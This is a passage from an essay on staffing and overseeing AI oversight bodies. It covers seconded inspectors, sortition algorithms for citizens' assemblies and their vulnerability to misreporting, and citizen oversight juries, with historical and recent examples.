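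UNMOVIC's record suggests that a body can lose most of its experienced staff, hire its own replacements and still reach sound conclusions if it has time to train them. UNMOVIC had more than two years between its first training courses and its first inspection. An AI inspectorate that lost two-thirds of its staff could not wait that long, because the models would have changed completely. UNMOVIC's record doesn't prove that hired inspectors are more competent than borrowed ones, because UNSCOM had already destroyed most of the weapons and Iraq gave UNMOVIC better access while American troops gathered nearby.

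Another drawback of direct employment is that a body's expertise may be lost when it closes. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, and according to The Herald, proposals to preserve its expertise failed. Seconded inspectors would at least have taken their knowledge back to a government that might use it.

### Officials on loan to the European Commission

For decades, the European Commission has borrowed officials from national governments, calling them seconded national experts. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, the Commission usually adds a daily allowance, and most stay for no more than four years. The Commission's rules forbid them to take outside instructions and normally keep them out of management posts.

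In *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008), Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former national experts seconded to the European Commission. While the experts worked in Brussels, their behaviour mainly reflected their department, their professional knowledge and the Commission as a whole, and much less their loyalty to the government that sent them. The Commission's influence on them largely disappeared once they went home.

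*On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (2015), by Trondal, Zuzana Murdoch and Benny Geys, examines the fear of national infiltration. Its survey of seconded experts also suggested that they can keep considerable independence from their governments. The two studies make it hard to maintain that secondees are simply agents of the state that pays them. Daily work with new colleagues seems to influence them a lot too.

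Both studies rely mainly on the experts' own accounts, and an official who was secretly reporting to a ministry would be unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire. They also describe typical behaviour, which is a poor guide to the risk of a leak. If each of 50 secondees had a 98% chance of being completely loyal to the host, the chance that at least one was not would be about 64%. One disloyal official among 50 does little damage in ordinary policy work, but may be enough to cause a serious leak in a body that holds unreleased models or secret safety tests.

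A secondee who helped design an international body's secret AI tests would return to a national ministry knowing what the tests contain, and would probably soon think like a national official again. A duty of confidentiality should therefore outlast the secondment.

### Whether secondees from different countries check one another

Seconding staff from several countries makes it harder for one country to shape a finding that everyone can see, since a German, a Kenyan and a Korean are unlikely to favour the same government. But UNSCOM drew inspectors from more than 40 nations, according to Global Policy Forum, and the reported eavesdropping still went on for about three years. Inspectors from other countries were no check on equipment that they did not operate or understand.

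Mixed teams need shared access to the evidence. Suppose a joint AI inspectorate has 12 evaluators, five of them seconded from the United States. If a manager picks two at random to examine an American model, the chance that both are American secondees is about 15%. Requiring that the two come from different governments removes that risk, though the second evaluator might still come from a close US ally. A stronger rule would let both evaluators rerun every test and give the final report to someone whose government has no stake in the developer.

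Few governments are neutral about frontier AI. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and many other countries depend on their models or hope to attract their data centres. Secondees from 20 countries might stop one another from favouring particular companies and still agree that strict tests would be bad for growth.

### Company influence and loans between AI institutes

Secondment protects against some kinds of company influence. Secondees have a secure job to return to, so they have less need to impress a developer who might be hiring, and their salary doesn't depend on industry funding. But the protection lasts only as long as they want to stay in government, and any expertise in frontier models they gain during the posting makes them more attractive to the companies.

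Secondment can also let companies regain influence through governments. A government that sees a developer as a national champion may want its secondee to go easy on that developer's model. The secondee might ignore a company lobbyist but still respond to the same argument from a minister. When a government is fighting with a developer, as the American administration was with Anthropic in early 2026, the pressure could instead produce an unfairly harsh report.

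In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a partnership under which their national AI institutes would explore personnel exchanges. A British agreement with Canada the following month provided for secondments. Little public information is available about who has moved since then. The institutes can also cooperate without exchanging staff, as the American and British ones did on Kimi K3.

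Secondments could help protect an oversight body from political capture by its host government. If the White House objected to a finding, a British evaluator at the American centre would have a job in London to go back to, whereas an American colleague might be out of work. But the host could easily respond by keeping the foreign evaluator away from sensitive results, and developers might similarly withhold access to unreleased models.

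UNMOVIC's rules are the better starting point for a permanent international inspectorate. Governments could pay into a common fund, and the inspectorate could use it to pay staff hired by open competition. To attract people from national institutes, governments could promise to take them back with normal seniority. Governments would have no say over these people's work or performance reviews while they were away. The inspectorate could still borrow specialists it could not hire, provided it publicly disclosed each loan and kept them off cases involving developers from the lending country.

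## How citizens are chosen by lot

In most appointment systems, somebody who knows the candidates chooses among them. Sortition selects members by lot instead. Governments use it mainly for citizens' assemblies, in which residents hear evidence, deliberate over several days and recommend a policy. A company can't influence a random draw by lobbying, and it can't spend years cultivating future members if nobody knows who they will be. But many people who are invited don't want to serve, and the corrections organisers make for this reintroduce some human influence.

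### From invitation to panel

Suppose a government wants a citizens' assembly on whether to license frontier AI models. The organisers first invite several thousand people at random. Those willing to take part join the candidate pool and fill in a form, typically covering age, gender, education and where they live, and sometimes their opinion on the issue. The organisers set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group, and software then draws a panel from the pool to meet all these quotas.

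Assembly organisers cannot compel people to serve, as courts can with jurors (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia 2023, *Mini-Public Selection*). The people who accept tend to be older and more educated than the population, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić 2026). Interest in the topic also affects who accepts. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues 2023) gives an example with numbers based on a real recruitment. The organisers of a climate panel invite 1,000 households and get 100 volunteers. People who are less concerned about climate change make up 20% of the population but only four of the volunteers. If the organisers chose ten volunteers purely at random, there would be about a 65% chance that none of those four got a seat. A quota matching the group's share of the population would reserve two seats for it.

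### Unequal chances and the reward for lying

Quotas make the panel match the population by giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. If a panel of ten is drawn from 80 graduate and 20 non-graduate volunteers in a country where half of adults have a degree, the quotas reserve five seats for each group. Each graduate then has a 5/80 chance of a seat (6.25%), and each non-graduate has a 5/20 chance (25%). A simple lottery would give everyone a 10% chance, but the panel would have eight graduates on average.

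Suppose one graduate claims not to have a degree. The pool then appears to contain 79 graduates and 21 non-graduates, and the liar's chance of a seat rises to 5/21, or about 24%. The real non-graduates' chances fall only from 25% to 24%, but if the liar gets a seat, the panel has six graduates instead of five. If ten graduates lie, each has a 5/30 chance, and on average they take 1.7 of the five seats meant for non-graduates.

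Flanigan, Liang and colleagues note that no selection method can both correct a skewed pool and remove the incentive to lie. Organisers can check ages and addresses, but it is hard to prove that someone has no degree and impossible to check an opinion. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan (2024), for *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, that people who misreport usually claim to belong to more marginalised groups, especially where the claim is hard to verify. People who misreport seem to act alone. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from assemblies with modest powers. A company facing a costly licensing decision would have more reason to organise the lying.

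A larger pool reduces the reward for lying. With 160 graduates and 40 non-graduates, lying raises a graduate's chance of being selected from about 3% to 12%, a gain of nine percentage points instead of nearly eighteen with the smaller pool.

### The choice between possible panels

Real assemblies set quotas for several characteristics at once, so a 70-year-old rural woman counts towards the quotas for age, gender and location. Many panels may satisfy all the quotas, so the organisers need a rule that sets each panel's chance of being chosen.

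The pool has *n* volunteers and the panel has *k* seats. For each group *g*, the quotas set a minimum *l(g)* and a maximum *u(g)*. A panel is valid if it has exactly *k* members, with between *l(g)* and *u(g)* from each group *g*. The selection problem is to choose a probability *p(P)* for each valid panel *P* so that these probabilities add up to 1. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of *p(P)* over all the valid panels that include that volunteer. The volunteers' chances add up to *k*, so the average is *k/n*, and nobody's chance can rise without somebody else's falling.

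Even finding one valid panel is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. There are also far too many panels to list, since the number of ways to pick 100 people from a pool of 1,000 has 140 digits.

Leximin, a rule that many organisers now use, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. It reflects the idea that every volunteer deserves a fair shot. Minimax instead makes the highest chance as low as possible, which limits what anyone can gain by lying. Baharav and Flanigan call their compromise Goldilocks. It minimises the sum of two ratios:

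highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

If every volunteer has the same chance, the score is 2. If the luckiest volunteer has three times the average chance and the unluckiest has a third of it, the score is 6.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes a method that assigns probabilities to whole panels instead of individuals. It maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread across the panels. If the quotas are the only constraint, every panel that meets them is equally likely. Drawing *k* names at random, and starting again until a draw met the quotas, would give the same result but take far too long. The software instead counts the valid panels and goes through the volunteers one by one, including each person with a probability equal to the share of the still possible panels that contain them. When there are too many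 quotas to count this way, it leaves some out of the count and discards any panel that breaks them.

### How the rules treat one liar

Quotas can exclude much of a pool, as an extreme case adapted from a proof by Flanigan and colleagues shows. A panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five urban and five rural members. The pool contains 25 urban graduates, 25 rural non-graduates and 50 rural graduates. To meet both quotas, the panel needs one urban non-graduate for every rural graduate it seats. The pool has no urban non-graduates, so the 50 rural graduates have no chance of a seat.

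One of them then claims to be an urban non-graduate. A valid panel can now include this person together with one of the other 49 rural graduates. The rules give these chances:

| Rule | The liar | Each of the other 49 rural graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 2.0% | 16% |
| Minimax | 19% | 0.4% | 19% |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 1.4% | 17% |
| Maximum entropy | 74% | 1.5% | 17% |

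Under Leximin, the liar is certain of a seat because the other 49 can get onto the panel only with the liar. Minimax keeps the liar's chance at 19%, but the other 49 then have almost no chance, at 0.4% each if they share their chances evenly, which Minimax does not require. If the pool were twice as large and still had only one liar, the liar's chance would fall to about 50% under Goldilocks and 54% under maximum entropy, but it would stay at 100% under Leximin.

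If quotas excluded half the pool, organisers would presumably notice and loosen the quotas. In the nine real pools that Baharav and Flanigan studied, every volunteer could be on at least one panel that met the quotas.

### Results on real pools

In seven of those nine pools, Goldilocks brought both the lowest and the highest chance of selection within 10% of the best possible. Minimax left at least one volunteer with practically no chance in eight of the nine. In the pool where the rules differed most, the highest chance was 3.5 times the best possible under Leximin and about 1.4 times under Goldilocks, though the lowest chance under Goldilocks was only 70% of the best possible.

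De Azevedo and Gölz had a larger collection of 86 pools from real assemblies, and the next table gives averages for the 47 on which they could compare all four methods. "Legacy" is an older method from the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same chance.

| Method | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Gini coefficient |
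|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% | 0.441 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% | 0.443 |
| Maximum entropy | 3.4% | 90.9% | 0.478 |
| Legacy | 2.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 |

Maximum entropy is less fair to the unluckiest volunteers than Leximin or Goldilocks. The high figures in the middle column are more worrying for an oversight body, because they mean that in at least half of these pools, somebody was certain or almost certain to get a seat under every method. A company that obtained the volunteers' forms could identify these people and approach them before the draw. Often a different method can't prevent this, because the quotas may require the only volunteer of a certain kind. The organisers would then have to loosen the quotas or recruit more people from the scarce groups.

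Maximum entropy did better on diversity. The usual software for Leximin and Goldilocks gives relatively few panels any chance of being chosen, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together and others never. De Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked whether the panels met them anyway. Maximum entropy was more likely to meet them by chance, while the usual software often had no chance of doing so. This would be useful in an AI assembly, because organisers can't set a quota for everything that might matter, such as owning technology shares. But a group that rarely volunteers will still have few members on the panel unless a quota protects it.

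How much a volunteer can gain by lying depends on the selection rule and the size of the pool. Flanigan and colleagues found in eight real pools that Leximin remained easy to exploit as the pool grew, while rules that penalise high chances of selection quickly became harder to exploit. Baharav and Flanigan simulated a volunteer who gave the most under-represented answer to every question. In two of the three pools they show, the volunteer gained far less under Goldilocks than under Maximin, a simpler version of Leximin. In the third, the quotas guaranteed some volunteers a seat, and Goldilocks reduced the gain only after the researchers duplicated the pool. Maximin did not reduce it even then. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that under maximum entropy the gain from lying shrinks with pool size about as fast as any method allows, provided there are enough volunteers of the types needed to fill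 a panel.

For an assembly that AI companies have reason to manipulate, Goldilocks therefore looks like a better default than Leximin. On average, it only slightly reduces the selection chances of the volunteers least likely to be chosen, and volunteers gain less by lying about themselves. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version of their method that aims for the individual chances Goldilocks produces while spreading probability over as many panels as possible, but within the time limit it worked on only 43 of the 86 pools. The basic maximum-entropy method worked on 78, and the eight pools where it failed all had quotas for at least eight characteristics.

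### Drawing the panel in public

A public draw lets people who have no reason to trust the organisers or their software check part of the process. The organisers use the software to prepare a list of 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, in which some panels may appear more than once. They publish the list before the draw, with code numbers in place of names. A volunteer whose code appears on 62 of the 1,000 panels can see that their chance of being chosen is 6.2%. The organisers then draw three numbered balls in front of an audience, and the panel with that number gets the seats.

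Fitting the probabilities to a list of 1,000 panels changes them slightly, but Baharav and Flanigan found that the highest and lowest chances of selection under Goldilocks stayed almost unchanged. Maximum entropy spreads probability over far too many panels to list, so organisers can publish a random sample of panels instead. With a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz calculate at least a 99% probability that nobody's chance is off by more than 2.5 percentage points. An error of that size would matter much more to someone with a 1% chance of selection than to someone with a 25% chance.

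The balls prove that nobody picked the winning panel from the list, but not that the organisers compiled the list honestly, since they could have left out panels that included a known critic of the government. An independent auditor could check by running the same software on the volunteers' forms. Maximum entropy makes cheating harder to excuse because the quotas and the pool determine exactly one correct distribution, whereas many distributions can give volunteers the same individual chances under Leximin. But organisers who publish a sample could still generate several lists and choose the one they like best. They could prevent this by using the result of a public event, such as that day's national lottery draw, to set the starting point for the software's random choices.

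### What a lottery leaves open to manipulation

A fair draw is little help if people are recruited into the pool improperly. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee recruiting for the Irish Citizens' Assembly brought in seven people through personal connections instead of following the procedure. Activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased, according to *Mini-Public Selection*. The seven recruits may not have changed any result, but the way they were chosen gave opponents reasonable grounds for suspicion.

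The invitation list can also have gaps. In Germany, organisers can recruit from only a limited number of places because local authorities hold residents' contact details. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, presents ways to choose the places at random so that every resident starts with the same chance of an invitation. A minister who chose the places could favour towns that hope to attract a data centre.

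Random invitations limit how far a company can pack the pool, because its supporters can't volunteer unless they get a letter. But supporters will still be overrepresented if they accept more often than other people. If a company's employees make up 0.1% of the population and the organisers send 10,000 letters, about ten employees will get one. If all ten accept and the pool has 500 people, they make up 2% of it, twenty times their share of the population. The organisers could exclude employees of AI developers, but not everyone who sympathises with those companies.

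Whoever writes the quotas has considerable influence too. An assembly on AI might reserve seats according to people's attitudes to the technology, and the result would then depend on which survey measured those attitudes and when. A company could try to influence the survey by advertising shortly beforehand. More simply, organisers who have already seen the pool can guarantee one volunteer a seat, while still holding a lottery, by adding a quota that only that person satisfies. Organisers should therefore publish the quotas before they open the volunteers' forms. If no panel can meet every quota, they should loosen the quotas in an order they announced in advance.

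Some members withdraw after the draw, often just before the first meeting. For *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) collected data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little education or insecure housing withdrew at higher rates, so withdrawals can undo what the quotas achieved. Organisers usually prepare alternates, who stand by to fill empty seats. Some draw a second panel.

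Assos and colleagues instead use past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of withdrawing, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. Assuming these estimates were right, they found that a group of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as having the whole pool on standby. When they tested the methods on actual withdrawals from three American assemblies, none was clearly best, partly because the estimates were poor for two of the assemblies.

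This method picks the best alternates instead of drawing them by lot, so someone who guesses which characteristics it needs could lie to get onto the standby list. A company with an ally on the list could then try to get the ally a seat by persuading the right member to withdraw. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, confirmed on real data that the approach often makes some people's selection certain. Their method chooses a panel that should stay balanced after withdrawals, and it lets organisers set a minimum and a maximum for everyone's chance of selection. Narrowing that range tends to move the final panel further from its quotas. For an oversight body, risking a slightly unbalanced panel seems better than risking that someone can arrange a seat in advance.

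Once members' names are known, the lottery no longer protects them from bribes or threats. Suppose a panel of 50 is drawn from a pool of 500, and a company wants to buy a majority. Before the draw, it would have to bribe about 260 volunteers to expect 26 of them on the panel. After the draw, it would have to bribe only 26 members, or six if the panel would otherwise vote 30 to 20 against it.

Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting. Organisers could give companies less opportunity to influence members by shortening that period, which would probably also reduce withdrawals, and by keeping members' names confidential until they have made their recommendations. Confidentiality would prevent journalists from looking for members' conflicts of interest. An auditor could privately check members' employers and shareholdings instead, but would be unlikely to discover an offer that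 a company made after the draw.

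## What citizens chosen by lot can oversee

A fair lottery can fill a panel with people no company picked, but most of them will know little about AI, and whoever teaches them gains some of the influence that the lottery took from the appointer. For this reason the political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), would have citizens chosen by lot answer narrow questions about whether officials have favoured a private interest, rather than write laws. He thinks they could answer such questions after hearing evidence for a few days.

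### Why Bagg would not have them write laws

Many advocates of sortition want a legislature chosen by lot, either on its own or alongside an elected chamber. They expect it to resemble the population and therefore to do what the population wants. Bagg thinks most people can handle complex political questions in the right setting, but he objects that even the most gifted would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers. A law on frontier AI, for example, also affects energy, defence and employment, and enforcing it uses money that the government could spend on something else.

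Attempts to shorten the training create other problems. Members who serve for years will probably form factions and start political careers, which exposes them to the same offers as elected politicians. Short terms leave members dependent on the staff who explain the issues to them. If each panel handles a single issue, somebody else has to decide which issues get a panel and which matter most when money is short. Bagg prefers a system in which an elected chamber proposes laws and citizens only approve or reject them, but those citizens would still have to understand how each law fits with the rest. He expects lobbyists to make extraordinary efforts to capture the organisers of any legislature chosen by lot.

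A lottery blocks some kinds of influence after the draw as well as before it. A nurse on the panel has no regulatory career to protect, so a company can't tempt her with the kind of job a regulator might expect to take next. It could still try to bribe or threaten her, but Bagg thinks the authorities can police that more easily than an unspoken understanding about a future job. Ordinary citizens are also less likely to share the blind spots of the political class. Bagg draws on the political theorist Peter Stone's rule that any selection method that allows good reasons for choosing someone also allows bad ones, while a lottery excludes both. Lotteries therefore make sense where excluding the bad reasons matters more than losing the good ones.

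Historically, governments used lotteries more to stop factions from taking over public offices than to represent the people. Medieval Italian republics drew lots, often from a small and unrepresentative pool, to make elections harder to manipulate. In ancient Athens, citizens chosen at random audited certain officials when they left office, which is close to what Bagg has in mind.

### Citizen oversight juries

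Bagg's main proposal is the citizen oversight jury, which would review a single government decision as a trial jury reviews a criminal charge. Suppose an agency licenses the auditors who check AI developers, and a consumer group claims that an official approved one auditor as a favour to a developer. The group and the agency would each present evidence to the jury. A law would already have defined the public interest at stake, such as auditors' financial independence from developers, and set the standard of proof. The jurors would then decide whether the group had proved its case.

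Jurors would serve for a few days, or a few weeks at most. Service would be compulsory, unlike in a citizens' assembly, so the jury would not consist of people who happened to be interested in AI. Both sides would argue openly for their positions. Bagg prefers this to a supposedly neutral teacher because jurors know that each side is trying to persuade them. Officials would also have less control over the agenda, since outside groups or anonymous government sources could bring the accusations.

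The details would vary with the decision. A review might start only when an outside group appeals, or automatically for every merger or defence contract above a certain value. A jury that found capture could overturn the decision or send it back to judges, experts or legislators for review. For a defence contract, the law might require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the winner had manipulated officials. For a merger, showing harm to the public interest might be enough. Bagg hopes that officials would behave better simply because a jury might review their work.

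The system would be harder to run for AI than for some other fields, because developers hold most of the evidence and can afford better lawyers than a consumer group can. An AI oversight jury would need the power to demand documents, and the government would probably have to pay for the challenger's expert witnesses. Otherwise informational capture could happen in the hearing itself.

Bagg worries most that juries would add one more body able to block change. An AI developer could challenge every restriction and keep selling its model while it waited for a verdict. The law could prevent this by keeping restrictions in force during a review. It could also limit juries to reviewing decisions that favour a developer, but then they couldn't help a company the government was treating unfairly for political reasons.

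### Objections about accountability

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, considers it undemocratic to let a few randomly chosen people decide for everyone. In Hennig, Lafont and colleagues' *Debating Sortition* (2023), a panel discussion that also included Bagg, she argues that other citizens would have to defer blindly to people they could not hold to account. She also doubts that the decisions would achieve much. A climate law may require millions of people to change how they live, but only the few who were chosen would have heard the arguments for it.

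Lafont criticises bodies that replace elected legislatures, but she supports citizens' assemblies that help the wider public make up its own mind. An oversight jury avoids much of her criticism, because elected politicians write the standard it applies and can abolish it if it works badly. A finding that an official had a conflict of interest also doesn't require millions of people to change their habits. But voters couldn't remove jurors who cleared a corrupt official, so a jury should not be the only way to challenge a decision.

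Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, worry more about corruption. An elected politician who sells favours risks losing the next election. Somebody chosen by lot will leave office regardless, and selling favours may be their best way to profit from the position. A company wouldn't have to make an explicit deal. If it became known for giving well-paid jobs to former members who had been helpful, later members would understand that they could be rewarded too.

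Governments could punish members who abuse their position, but Landa and Pevnick expect cautious people would then refuse to serve. The organisers could replace those who refuse with people of the same age and education, but the replacements might take more risks or care more about fame. Compulsory service would prevent this, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict personal freedom too much. That objection is strong against making someone sit in a legislature for two years, but much weaker against a week of jury duty, which many countries already require.

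Landa and Pevnick also argue that the right length of service is hard to find. Lobbyists have more time to win over members who serve long terms, while short terms leave members dependent on civil servants, who can delay a change until the members have gone. Deciding how much power to give the body is similarly hard, because the power it needs to achieve much also makes it worth capturing.

Bagg's juries reduce these problems but don't remove them. A company has little time to win over someone who serves for five days, and the jurors don't need civil servants to carry out a long programme. Rewards after service would also be easier to notice. Moving from government to a developer is an ordinary career step for an AI tester, but a bus driver who became a developer's consultant after a favourable verdict would attract questions. The company could still try to avoid notice by waiting a few years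 or by hiring the driver's son instead.

*Constituency Juries* (2025) offers a different compromise on length of service. It proposes that each elected representative report monthly to about 50 randomly chosen constituents, who could censure the representative or trigger a recall election. Jurors would have to serve for three months, and their terms would overlap. The head of an AI agency could report to a similar jury. Experienced jurors could then teach new ones how the agency works, so new jurors would depend less on its staff, but companies would have three months to approach each juror.

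Landa and Pevnick conclude that the public should treat a randomly chosen body's findings as useful but not binding. For AI, a reasonable middle course is to let a jury send a decision back for review but not overturn it. A developer would gain less by corrupting the jurors, because judges or legislators would still have to examine the decision.

### What assemblies and trial juries have managed

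The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members chosen by lot and a Supreme Court judge as its chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution then banned in almost all circumstances. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion, and in a referendum in May 2018 about 66% of voters supported repealing the ban. Parliament legalised abortion later that year. The assembly's climate recommendations influenced a 2019 government plan, but politicians did much less with its proposals on referendums and fixed-term parliaments.

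The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had a far broader task. The government asked the convention's 150 members how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially fair way. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he quickly rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. In 2021 parliament passed a climate law with weaker versions of many of the others. The members met again that year and gave the government's response about three out of ten.

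The Irish assembly had more effect on abortion, where its central question was fairly narrow and a referendum was the obvious next step. This fits Bagg's argument, but the French members also faced much stronger economic interests. Neither assembly had to establish whether an official had behaved corruptly, but Bagg sees the Irish assemblies as a kind of oversight because they put questions on the agenda that the main parties had avoided.

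Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions* (2002), studied about 300 randomly chosen Britons who spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime policy. The participants knew more about the subject afterwards, and many changed their opinions. But someone who learns facts about prisons in a weekend may still be unable to tell which of two criminologists is right, and in a dispute about AI that ability matters more than knowing facts.

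Trial juries provide better evidence on how well citizens chosen by lot weigh conflicting claims. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 American criminal trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. In 19% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% it did the reverse.

Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because most defendants were convicted. The judges would have convicted 83% of defendants and the juries convicted 67%, so they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their verdicts had been unrelated (0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33). The actual rate was a little under halfway between that figure and perfect agreement. Agreement also doesn't prove that either the judges or the juries were right.

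Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the study with more than 300 trials in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005) and found almost the same rate of agreement. They found little evidence that complicated facts or law explained the disagreements. Judges seemed willing to convict on less proof than juries. These results are encouraging for oversight juries, though few of those trials can have involved anything as unfamiliar as how a language model works internally. The difference in the proof required also suggests that a jury applying a criminal standard would miss some captured decisions that a judge would catch. If a verdict only triggers another review, the law can reasonably ask for less proof.

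### Steering and bribery

The French convention worked closely with its organisers and with legal and technical experts, who helped turn its ideas into draft laws. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions for *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022), found that the organisers and experts had significant influence but that the members kept their freedom of choice. Observers can more easily see an expert push a proposal than notice a proposal that nobody mentioned.

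An assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland shows how difficult steering is to detect. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, helped fund the assembly and hosted it on its premises over four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers drew 40 of them in a weighted lottery. A professor from the centre, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory talk on AI, which included Swiss projects, and spoke again the next day. The assembly also heard from two members of parliament and the Swiss organisation CH++.

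The members made 20 proposals, including an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow good practice, and lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example of a recipient. By the end, members on average viewed AI more favourably than before.

The organisers may not have steered anyone. In the centre's survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and 10% trusted technology companies. In the exit survey, members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But members could judge only the speakers they had heard, and no second group heard different ones. Organisers could test for steering by splitting an assembly at random, giving each half different speakers and comparing their votes. An organisation that might benefit from the recommendations should also let somebody else choose the speakers.

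Bribery is a separate danger, and trial juries have faced it. A juror in the 1987 trial of the Mafia boss John Gotti sold his vote for $60,000, and the jury acquitted Gotti. In 2024, during a fraud trial in Minneapolis, someone left about $120,000 in a gift bag at a juror's home and promised more for an acquittal. The juror called the police. Her name was not public, but the defendants had access to it.

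Citizens' assemblies have attracted more complaints about recruitment and experts than about bribes, but this is not very reassuring, because interest groups have little reason to corrupt a body that only gives advice, as Landa and Pevnick point out. They add that the citizens' assembly in British Columbia considered electoral reform, a subject whose winners and losers were not obvious in advance. A jury that could deprive an AI developer of a licence would be a much more attractive target.

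The voting rule affects how many jurors a company would have to bribe. Suppose all 12 jurors believe a decision was corrupt. The company needs to bribe only one of them if the verdict must be unanimous, but six if seven votes are enough. If each juror has an 80% chance of reporting an offer, the company has a 20% chance of bribing one juror without being reported, but only about a 0.006% chance of bribing six. A majority rule is therefore much safer against bribery when the evidence is clear, though in a close case the company might need to bribe only one juror.

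### Citizens' panels on AI

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked randomly selected residents how local government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 people started work in early May. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* both give the number as 29, and the latter adds that they worked for about 40 hours over three weekends. The difference may mean that 11 members, more than a quarter of the assembly, dropped out.

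The citizens approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The recommendations cover subjects such as privacy, transparency and human oversight, and KNKX reported in July that county council members would consider turning them into law. The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* explained beforehand that the council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out and why. An outside group was also to evaluate the process. A duty to reply is a useful safeguard because it keeps a government from quietly ignoring proposals it dislikes.

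AI companies have consulted the public too. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, reviews these attempts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). In 2022 Meta organised online discussions about harassment on its virtual-reality platform among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and it later held two smaller forums on generative AI. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit partner asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. A model trained on the resulting principles was less biased in some areas than the company's standard one. But a small internal team, with some outside advice, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

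OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In all these cases the company chose the question and could ignore the answer, so the exercises were as much market research as oversight.

Some plans are more ambitious. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that calls for a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI, though the call came from an assembly of stakeholders rather than people chosen by lot. The campaign group Citizens' Track on AI wants citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly join or replace the appointed members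 of OpenAI's board. But directors have to choose executives and judge strategy, and by Bagg's argument such open-ended work would leave the citizens dependent on the managers they were supposed to supervise.

Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, suggest that a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and governments, could instead act as a witness that all sides can believe. They think companies and governments might agree to slow down if each could be confident that the others were doing the same. Evaluators could check what happens inside the laboratories, but a rival government won't necessarily trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own definitions of risk.

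Observing whether someone has kept an agreement is closer to the narrow tasks that Bagg recommends. But the assembly would still depend on the evaluators for its facts, and choosing members by lot doesn't protect those whose government might punish them when they get home.

### Which AI questions suit a jury

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that citizens' assemblies decide how much risk society should accept and later judge whether institutions respected those limits. An assembly could also agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Xiyue would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, because it requires speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. This division is sensible for AI oversight, though a jury that sits briefly is better suited to reviewing institutions than a large assembly.

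Citizens chosen by lot are suited to checking appointments if the government has published its rules. When the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns as head of the American AI testing centre, a citizens' jury could have asked whether the department had applied the same standard to his job at Anthropic as to other candidates' industry ties. Without a published standard, the jurors would have had to invent one. They would also be poor judges of which of two qualified researchers was better.

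Conflicts of interest are easier for jurors to oversee. Jurors can see that a developer paid for an expert's laboratory without understanding the developer's model. They could compare the expert's declaration with the rules and decide whether the expert should have sat out the model's evaluation.

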